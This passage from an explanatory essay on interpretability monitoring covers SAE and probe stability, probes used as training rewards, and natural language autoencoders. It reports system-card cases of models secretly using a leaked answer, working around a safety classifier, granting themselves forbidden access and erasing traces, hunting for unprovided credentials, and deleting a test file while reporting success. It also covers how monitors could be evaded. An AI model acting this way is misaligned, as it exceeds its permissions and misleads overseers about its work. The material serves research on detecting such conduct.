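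Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average, although they used a looser matching rule and a smaller dictionary. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, while the unstable ones were mostly about surface details such as word fragments. Together, the unstable features of one SAE covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, but divided it into different features.

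A common "deception" feature would therefore have a fair chance of reappearing after refitting. A rare one would be less likely to reappear, because unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones.

Starting the refit from the old SAE instead of random weights avoids much of this reshuffling. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the features keep their numbers, and only around 5% adapted noticeably when a language model learned to handle images. But keeping the number makes it tempting to keep the label too, and the refusal features show why that is risky. A careful refit would go roughly like this:

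1. Run the old and new models on the same texts and save the activations. If the texts differ, a change in the text can look like a change in the model.
2. Fit the SAE again, starting from the old one. This may take only a few million activations, but they have to come from the kind of text the monitor will read.
3. Compare each feature with its predecessor, both by direction and by the texts that activate it.
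4. Write a new label from the new model's excerpts and score it. A high score proves little by itself. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random, so that training had no say in when a feature was active, and still about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.
5. Test the label on confirmed cases of the concept and on similar innocent cases, and use them to set the threshold.
6. Steer with the feature again, because post-training can change what a feature does to the output, as it did in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

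A probe has no dictionary to match or label, but it needs confirmed cases even sooner, because it can't be fitted without them.

### Confirmed examples of an intention

Confirmed cases of toxicity are easy to find because a classifier can label thousands of replies in minutes. Old examples also remain valid for the new model, since a reply's toxicity doesn't depend on its source.

Suppose researchers catch a model deliberately failing a test to hide its abilities, and then train it further. If they run the old transcript through the retrained model, that model is only reading about a failed test and doesn't have the original intention to fail. A monitor refitted on such transcripts would probably learn to detect the topic again instead of the intention.

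Few cases are needed. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent confirmed cases, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like them, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. But cases take longer to find as training makes scheming rarer. If a model still schemes in one answer out of 10,000, somebody has to examine about 290,000 answers to collect 29 cases, and has to be able to recognise scheming.

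Using the old monitor to speed up the search makes the result less trustworthy. Suppose the old monitor catches most crude lies and no subtle ones. All the confirmed cases will then be crude lies, and the refitted monitor could get a perfect score on them while still missing every subtle lie.

In practice, researchers use substitutes for spontaneous behavior, such as instructed lies or model organisms. A refit that works on a substitute may still fail on the spontaneous behavior. In the lie detector experiment, a probe caught nearly all the instructed lies but missed most of the spontaneous ones, although those were milder.

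### Internal signals as rewards

Some researchers want to use internal signals as rewards during training, which puts training pressure on the same tools others use to check the result. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, from Goodfire, did this to reduce factual errors in Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes then reward good retractions and corrections. The "features" in the title are probes rather than labelled SAE features.

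As in the lie detector experiment, the reward probes read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training. The full system made 58% fewer factual errors, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which seems to make it more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

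Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations. The reward probes were as good at picking the best of 32 attempts as they were on the original model's activations, though this was a single run. The probes that flag errors were right 85–88% of the time and caught 56–61% of errors. They had an AUC of 0.94 before training, but that is a different measure from an easier test, so it is hard to say how much worse they got.

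Critics call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a short post from February 2026, argues that optimization pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Prasad and colleagues concede that more training might have this effect. In their experiment, it was easier for the model to become more accurate than to fool the probe, but this may not hold for a behavior that training otherwise rewards, as it often does deception.

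Losing an independent test of whether the model became honest would be more serious. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, for training and more powerful ones, such as activation verbalizers, for testing. It also acknowledges that the tools share assumptions about how models store concepts, which limits how independent the test can be.

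One argument for rewards based on internal signals is that every reward is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and rewarding only the text can also teach a model to conceal things. Internal signals might also show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, which text often can't. That seems a good reason to study such rewards in small models, but the evidence so far is too thin to justify using them in a frontier model whose developers have no other way to check for deception.

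Goodfire also has a more ambitious plan that depends on feature labels. When a model trains on maths answers written in pirate slang, it learns both the maths and the slang. Goodfire wants to split each training update into labelled features and keep only the maths. Simply blocking the "pirate" direction fails because the model learns another way to express the slang. Under Goodfire's plan, a wrong label would change what the model learns, as well as mislead an auditor. Goodfire says that the drift of feature meanings during training may be its hardest problem.

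Refitting a probe during training could make matters worse. Training against a frozen probe penalises one direction, and developers can fit a new probe afterwards to look for the concept in others. If they instead refit the probe every hundred steps and penalise each new direction it finds, the model may end up encoding the concept in a way that no simple probe can read. Neither Wehner and Fritz nor Prasad and colleagues tested this. Developers could also try to train models to stay readable. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a step towards this by adapting the model to the SAE.

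## Intention features in the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can also monitor a model's internal signals during training without using them to set rewards. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, is one of the fullest public accounts of intention labels being used on a frontier model. Features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" activated while the model broke rules on coding tasks, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

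Most of these analyses used early versions of the model. Anthropic believes that the model's overly aggressive actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version.

### From features to flagged transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through one version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To find features for a concept, an automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts that differed in that concept, such as one where an assistant hides a mistake and one where it admits the mistake. The concepts included deception, unsafe behavior, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The researchers added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

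This is better than searching labels for keywords, because a feature has to respond to the difference between the two texts. But if the texts are stories about deception, the feature may still respond only to such stories. Anthropic gives no examples of the pairs or error rates for the chosen features.

During post-training, the researchers periodically sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded each feature's highest strength over all the tokens $t$ in a transcript:

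$$m_i = \max_t f_i(x_t)$$

They flagged the transcript if $m_i$ was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction involving it. After another filter for notable or concerning behavior, people reviewed the worst clusters.

A flag is weak evidence by itself. About 1% of ordinary transcripts will pass the threshold for any given feature, and with 50 unrelated features, about 40% will pass at least one threshold. Longer transcripts are also more likely to pass because they have more tokens on which the feature could be strong. If 1% of short transcripts pass, about 10% of transcripts ten times as long will pass. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the later steps.

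Removing the clusters about reading and fiction addresses the most common fault of a "deception" label, that it matches text about deception rather than acts of deception. But if Claude chooses which clusters to remove by reading the text, it may also remove cases where deception leaves no sign in the text, which are the cases where people most want internal monitoring. Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged transcripts turned out to be concerning, or how many bad ones the features missed. The few examples it presents do support its modest claim that the method can be useful.

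In one example, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched for, and eventually found, files about how its task would be scored. In another, "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" features activated as the model got around the limits of its tools.

A third example is harder to interpret. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while the model considered it. Anthropic worries that rewarding an action that the model represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. This worry depends almost entirely on the label being accurate. If the feature was active for some other reason, such as the model preparing to explain an awkward workaround, the reward was probably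 harmless.

### Why the training signal matters

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this pipeline had revealed, but reports that "we never used feature activations as a direct training signal". The reward therefore didn't directly encourage Mythos Preview to encode manipulation in a way that the features would miss, unlike the probe penalty that Wehner and Fritz used in training their models. Ordinary drift could still have made the labels inaccurate, but an inactive feature can be trusted more than if the model had been trained against that feature.

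Fixing problems that a monitor finds is still an indirect form of training pressure, so the word "direct" is important. How much this matters depends on the fix. Suppose a faulty task leads the model to cheat in 100 episodes, and a "cheating" feature is active in 60 of them. If the developers repair the task, all 100 opportunities to cheat disappear, whether or not the feature was active. If they delete only the 60 flagged episodes, the model is still rewarded for the 40 in which the feature was inactive, which selects for cheating that the feature doesn't detect. Anthropic doesn't say which kind of fix it used, but occasional decisions by people probably put much less pressure on the features than a penalty at every training step.

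### The leaked answer

Two of the most detailed cases come from Anthropic's own use of the model as a coding assistant. In one, the instructions forbade the model to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without telling anyone. It also widened the confidence interval (the stated range of uncertainty) around the number, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

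Anthropic looked at which features were active at each point and at what an activation verbalizer wrote about the activations:

| Moment | Active features | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| The search | None of concern | – |
| The answer appears | Cheating, having privileged information, "point of no return" | "I cannot undo seeing this information" |
| The model writes that its actions were unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" | "argumentative momentum toward self-justification" |
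| The model chooses the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability" |

The labels add least to the transcript in the last row. The model had seen the forbidden answer, used it without saying so, and written about how to make its uncertainty look plausible. A reader could conclude from the transcript alone that it was hiding something. The text was also about appearances, so the features could have been responding to that topic.

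They may add more in the first row, because a careless search and a deliberate one can look identical. Anthropic takes the lack of concerning features as a sign that the search was an accident. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such features are active during deliberate searches, which nobody has measured. Suppose there is initially a 30% chance that the search was deliberate, and the features are active in 5% of accidental searches. Finding them inactive lowers that chance to 18% if they are active in half of deliberate searches, and to 4% if they are active in 90%.

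There is some reason to think it isn't very low. The "snooping" feature activated when the model got around its tool limits, and features related to cheating activated later in the same session. That is more reassuring than the game in *The Secret Agenda*, where most deception features stayed inactive while the models lied. But after the leak, the features had much more to respond to, including the model's own written reasoning about the problem.

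Anthropic suggests that the model in the third row regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But if the search was an accident, the model was telling the truth when it said it hadn't meant to see the answer. It may have used a true statement to excuse what it did next. Or the "theft rationalization" feature may be active whenever someone explains that they didn't mean to do something, honestly or not. One could check by measuring the feature's activation on transcripts in which a model sees an answer by accident, explains this truthfully and reports it.

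A check of this kind would also help with a more general problem: researchers can choose from many labels after they know what the model did. Suppose 200 features are active on each token and one label in 200 sounds sinister. Then a typical token will have one active feature with a sinister label, and a transcript will have thousands. Several related features that activate at the relevant moment are better evidence than one, but measuring how much better requires a comparison with similar innocent transcripts.

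### The blocked setting

In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the classifier was right, then immediately planned a workaround that left the setting out but made it easy for the user to add. As it wrote the plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation activated, although the plan's text mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked this attempt too, and the model gave up and wrote a clean script.

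Anthropic concludes that the features track the model's getting around a check, and not a belief that doing so was wrong. The features alone might suggest that the model was knowingly sneaking something past the classifier. But when the classifier first intervened, the verbalizer's descriptions presented the request as legitimate and the workaround as necessary, and one of them called leaving the setting to the user "the right call".

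That seems right, and the feature labeled "policy violation" further supports it. The feature was active when the model first tried to include the setting and again when it agreed that it shouldn't have, which are opposite attitudes to the same rule. The feature apparently represents that something violates a policy, whether or not the model approves.

The secrecy features also don't show who was meant to be deceived. The plan hid the setting from the classifier but included a comment telling the user to add it. Intending to deceive means intending to make somebody believe something false, and a label like "secrecy" doesn't identify who would be deceived or what they would believe.

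The verbalizer doesn't settle the question either. Its descriptions come from the moment of the first block, but the secrecy features activated later, as the model wrote its plan, and the model could have treated the two moments differently. A verbalizer can also be wrong, because its training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A better test would be to state clearly in the instructions that leaving the setting to the user also breaks the rule. A model that had misunderstood should then stop, while one that meant to evade the classifier might try something else.

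Labels could be most useful where an action has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. In a third session, the model gave itself access it wasn't supposed to have and made the workaround erase itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic considers technically plausible. But features labeled as strategic manipulation and as concealed or deceptive actions activated, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

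These readings favour the guilty explanation, but the context was already suspicious because the model had called its own plan "sneaky". The labels would be more convincing if the same features stayed inactive when the model tidied up after legitimate work. Anthropic reports no such comparison. It hasn't observed this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

### Turning "unsafe and risky code" up and down

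A feature can be active during a bad action without causing it. Anthropic tested this in a session where a user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it lacked the signing credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it.

A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off during the search and peaked near its riskiest step. Other active features concerned persistence after failure, fallback methods, and the discovery of rewards, the last of which responds to phrases like "jackpot". Anthropic found evidence that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Anthropic speculates that the drive to do what the user wanted outweighed this awareness.

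Weakening and strengthening the "unsafe" feature both reduced the searching. Weakening it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, without considering the risky action. Strengthening it made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse to go on, at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. If the feature had been driving the search, strengthening it should have increased the searching. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did make the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

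Anthropic explains this by saying that such features represent both the risky action and something negative about it. A little steering makes the idea of the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. With more steering, the negative association triggers a refusal.

The explanation is easy to write as a formula. At steering strength $\alpha$, let $I(\alpha)$ be the chance that the model considers the action and would carry it out unless it refuses, and let $R(\alpha)$ be the chance that it refuses. Then

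$$P(\text{action}) = I(\alpha)\,\bigl(1-R(\alpha)\bigr)$$

Here is an invented example in which both chances rise with $\alpha$:

| Feature | $I$ | $R$ | Chance of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 0.10 | 0 | 10% |
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Moderately strengthened | 0.80 | 0.20 | 64% |
| Strongly strengthened | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9% |

The formula also suggests why the credentials session showed no initial rise. If the model is already almost certain to think of the action, $I$ can barely increase. For example, if $I$ is 0.95 before steering and 0.97 after moderate strengthening, and the refusal rates are those in the table, the chance of the action falls from 90% to 78%.

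As further support, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors, derived from stories about characters who feel those emotions. The ten closest emotions were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But these three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature's direction, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. The ten emotions are probably also similar to each other, so they shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

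The steering was artificial because it added the feature's direction at every token, including those in the user's request, whereas the feature came and went in the original session. A signal of danger at every token might be enough to cause a refusal. Anthropic also does not report a control with random directions for this experiment. Random steering could easily disrupt a search for credentials, although it would be less likely to produce refusals when applied in one direction and ordinary work when applied in the other.

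Even so, the result makes it much harder to infer a motive from a label. When an "unsafe" feature is active during a risky action, it may be part of what led the model to act, or part of what nearly stopped it. To find out which, researchers would have to steer in both directions at several strengths and look at how the behavior changed as well as how often. The sliders in *The Secret Agenda* that failed to stop a lie at either extreme might have had a different effect at settings in between.

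The monitoring pipeline flags only the strongest activations, so it could miss much of the misbehavior if natural activations work like steering. In that case, the model would be most likely to refuse when activations are strongest, and moderate activations might accompany more of the bad actions. This can't be true in every case, because the pipeline did flag some misbehavior, and steering strengths are not directly comparable to natural ones. Anthropic could test this possibility by reviewing a random sample of transcripts with moderate activations.

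Such a feature's dual role is also a good reason not to train against it. Penalizing activation of the "unsafe and risky code" feature could remove the model's ability to recognize that an action is unsafe, along with the idea of taking it.

### What preceded destructive actions

Anthropic had stronger evidence about what caused another behavior, in which the model took hard-to-reverse actions without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers took real internal transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue them many times while they steered it. For the steering, they tested a large set of emotion vectors, vectors for personality traits, and SAE features whose labels seemed relevant.

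Three groups had reliable effects. Steering towards positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, had the opposite effect, and so did traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

None of these groups consists of labels about wanting to cause harm, although someone looking for a motive would probably have started with features for malice or sabotage. The important factor seems to have been whether the model stopped to think. "Peaceful" isn't a motive either, and may just go with a readiness to act without hesitating.

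The steering result is more convincing than the readings from single sessions because Anthropic also compared otherwise similar transcripts without steering, looking at the steps before a destructive action and the steps before the model paused to think. Positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, while negative emotions and careful traits were less active, which agrees with the steering result.

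### When post-training changes what a feature does

Anthropic also tried to find out which bad behaviors post-training had created. It cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the base model and the post-trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became considerably more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. (The base model was continuing a transcript that another version had begun, so some of its bad behavior may come from hints already in the text.)

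The researchers found it difficult to establish that these changes matched changes in feature strength, for instance that a "cheating" feature became more active as the model cheated more. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect did not clearly correlate with how much its activation had shifted.

A simple calculation shows why this is a problem for anyone comparing labels over time. Suppose a feature with strength $f$ changes the model's tendency to take some action by $g f$, where $g$ is the effect per unit of strength. If post-training changes them to $f'$ and $g'$, the feature's contribution changes by

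$$g'f' - g f$$

If the feature's strength rises from 2 to 3 while its effect falls from 0.5 to −0.2, its contribution goes from 1.0 to −0.6. The feature is more active but now makes the action *less* likely, so someone who looked only at a chart of its strength could wrongly conclude that the risk had grown.

The dual role is one possible explanation. If post-training strengthens the link between "unsafe" and refusing, the same feature could change from mostly suggesting the action to mostly preventing it. Anthropic doesn't test this. Some of the change may also come from the SAE. Anthropic trained it on one version of the model from post-training, so its features may fit the base model less well. Galichin and colleagues similarly found that base-model features for refusal mostly didn't carry over to a chat model.

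A label can therefore go out of date even if the feature is active on exactly the same texts as before and the label still describes them well, because the feature's effect on what the model does may have changed. Only repeating the steering would reveal this, since any further excerpts would still fit the label.

For some of the new bad behaviors, searching the training data for their key phrases and commands was much simpler and worked better. The researchers found examples where training had rewarded very similar behavior. This suggested to Anthropic that some of the changes came from specific training examples rather than a broad shift in the model's internal mechanisms.

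### Missing features and awareness of tests

Sometimes the SAE had no feature for a concept that seemed important. In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It later reported success without mentioning the deletion.

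A feature for self-aware rule breaking activated during the deletion, which casts some doubt on the model's stated reasoning. On roughly 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer also produced descriptions about being graded, though the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. It trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one. If so, a monitor built only from SAE features could not have flagged this awareness at any threshold.

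Awareness of being tested is easier to study than an intention, because researchers know whether a conversation is a test. Anthropic ran many invented scenarios in which another model played the user. It removed those that mentioned testing, then looked for signs of awareness in the text and in the verbalizer's descriptions. It found such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about a test. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

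As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 real coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This gives a rough false positive rate, which the intention features lack. Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real conversations with more at stake.

A probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both had the same label, but at least one must often have been responding to something other than awareness of a test.

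### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from late May, describes essentially the same pipeline and repeats that feature activations were never a direct training signal. Both statements describe how one model was trained and make no promise about later ones. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, and Claude Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations according to its *System Card* (2026). Because the effects of features changed within a single model's post-training, labels and steering results from Mythos Preview can't be assumed to hold for any of these models.

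For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also tried the opposite direction, starting with transcripts already flagged for concerning behavior and giving a Claude-based investigator tools to examine their SAE features. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state didn't match its stated reasoning.

In some cases, which Anthropic calls "knowing dishonesty", the activations suggested that the model knew its answer was wrong. In one, a user asked it to describe an image that wasn't there. The model made up a description without acknowledging in its reasoning that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature activated. In another, a "not legitimate" feature activated when the model gave up a correct claim because the user had objected.

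"Missing attachment" is a much easier label to check than "strategic manipulation", because researchers can give the model the same request with and without an image and see whether the feature changes. If the feature reliably tracks the missing image, its activation and the false description together are evidence that the model had the relevant information and contradicted it. This evidence doesn't depend on a label for deception. But it wouldn't prove that the information reached the part of the network that produced the description, or that the model intended to mislead anyone. Anthropic also notes that the dishonesty wasn't necessarily strategic.

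In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that suppressing directions related to test awareness mainly made the model more cooperative with misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. In Opus 4.8, suppressing such directions also substantially increased unprompted deception and important omissions. However, the steering measurably reduced output quality, and control directions with no relevant meaning had smaller effects of the same kind, so not all of the increase is due to the model being less aware of tests.

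Anthropic used a verbalizer instead of SAE features to look for awareness of graders in Opus 4.8. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and had the verbalizer describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned grading although neither the prompt nor the model's text did. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those where the prompt mentioned grading, a classifier judged that the model was trying to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates.

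The sampling alone could miss many cases. If signs of awareness appear on 10% of an episode's tokens, as in the episode with the deleted test, 50 random tokens will almost certainly include at least one. If they appear on only 1%, the sample will miss them about 60% of the time. False descriptions by the verbalizer would raise the estimate, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 5%.

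## Explanations that models write of activations

The activation verbalizer that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is one half of a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. An NLA writes a new description of each activation, a few short paragraphs long, without using a dictionary or fixed labels. It can therefore mention a concept for which an SAE has no feature. But it stops learning to describe activations when its own training ends, so its descriptions, like labels, can become outdated as the model changes.

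### How the autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations they are supposed to explain. The *verbalizer* reads a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and writes an explanation. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Let $h$ be the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ the explanation and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction. Training makes this error as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

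$$\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than giving the average every time.

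An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it was never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries before using reinforcement learning. They cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

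This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. A KL penalty helps keep the text readable by holding the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start, but it doesn't ensure that the explanations are true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proved that no reconstruction score can show that the words mean what they appear to mean. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If $\sigma$ is the swap, then

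$$\mathrm{AR}(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

The FVE would be the same, but a person reading the explanations would take every lie for the truth. The warm start makes such a thorough swap unlikely, because it teaches both halves to use words in their ordinary sense. Smaller departures from ordinary usage do occur, at least in toy models. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on template stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording.

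### Hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Claude NLAs for hidden codes by rewriting explanations without changing their meaning and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the explanations hid a code in the choice or order of words, the FVE should have dropped much more. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but those changes also remove information.

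The explanations contain many false claims about the text the target model was reading. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split Opus 4.6's explanations into claims and check each one against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, but only 28% about a person or other named thing and 24% about a detail. For example, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject of a passage on Korean historical records but named a source that the passage never mentions. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

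Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur in the explanations. This is sensible, but repetition isn't independent confirmation, because neighboring activations resemble each other and one verbalizer may well make the same mistake about all of them. The evidence for the rule also comes from claims about the input text, and nobody knows whether it works as well for claims about what the model intends.

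The researchers also found strong agreement between the explanations and the active SAE features, though the explanations were often too specific to compare precisely. This agreement suggests that the verbalizer didn't invent the concept, but both tools could be responding to the topic of the text.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' explanations had no support in the source text. Yet a judge given only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 97% of the time.

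An explanation can be both false and useful. In one example, the source text gives a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that somebody's real name comes next, but suggests the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Training rewards any words that help rebuild the activation, and a wrong name that resembles the right one probably helps.

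When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs of their own, false claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. The rate was flat in the Claude NLAs, and the difference may come from the models or the way of counting. A modified method, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for narrowing the whole range of activations that would fit its explanation. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in false claims, but it can still reward unsupported wording.

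*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B. One had an ordinary warm start, and the other had a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and 7.6% of its claims were plausible, while the other had an FVE of 0.68 and 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The FVE therefore barely reflected a tenfold difference in accuracy. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on those words.

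Reinforcement learning removed some errors. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. A false statement can remain if it varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn to use it.

Dingeto changed one claim at a time in explanations from the released Qwen NLA to measure how much the reconstruction depends on each. Changing the claim made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the result weakens the case for taking a good reconstruction as support for a particular sentence in the explanation.

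For oversight, a reader most needs to be able to tell a true account of the model from a false one. Denamganaï tested this with language models as readers, on a scale where 0% is what a reader achieves with mismatched explanations and 100% is perfect. Readers of the Qwen NLA's explanations scored 58–74% at identifying which conversation an activation came from. A language model judge scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at choosing the true account of a conversation over similar false ones, but at least 92% when it had the transcript instead of the explanations. Readers that compared accounts using the reconstructor scored about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma, but showed no significant gain once the true account was paraphrased.

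### Editing an explanation to change behavior

With an NLA, researchers can steer a model by editing a sentence. They pass the original explanation $z$ and an edited version $z'$ through the reconstructor, and add a multiple of the difference to the activation:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation of the activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". They then changed the rabbit and related words in the explanation to refer to a mouse, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model switched to "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

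In the other experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) offered a reward for even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, which made odd answers much more common. Steering in a random direction had less effect. Because the edit didn't include a specific number for the model to repeat, the researchers took this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward.

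Šekrst and Geld (2026) interpret this more cautiously in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The difference contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The activation clearly affects the choice, but it could represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers rather than a belief.

The steering direction in the editing experiment comes entirely from the reconstructor, so the experiment mainly shows that the reconstructor turns words into directions that have the intended effect on the target model. The same edit might have steered the model even if the original explanation had been a lucky guess from the context.

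Explanations also rarely state what caused a behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who include three of the NLA's developers, tested whether interpretability tools help to predict the effects of changing a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. An AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change the behavior. Its predictions were no better with NLA explanations, SAE features or answers from a question-answering verbalizer than with the transcript alone.

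The explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In a related test, Denamganaï put hints into prompts and found that a probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise found that reconstructing an activation better doesn't necessarily mean reconstructing the behavior better.

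### Checking for awareness of a test without knowing the answer

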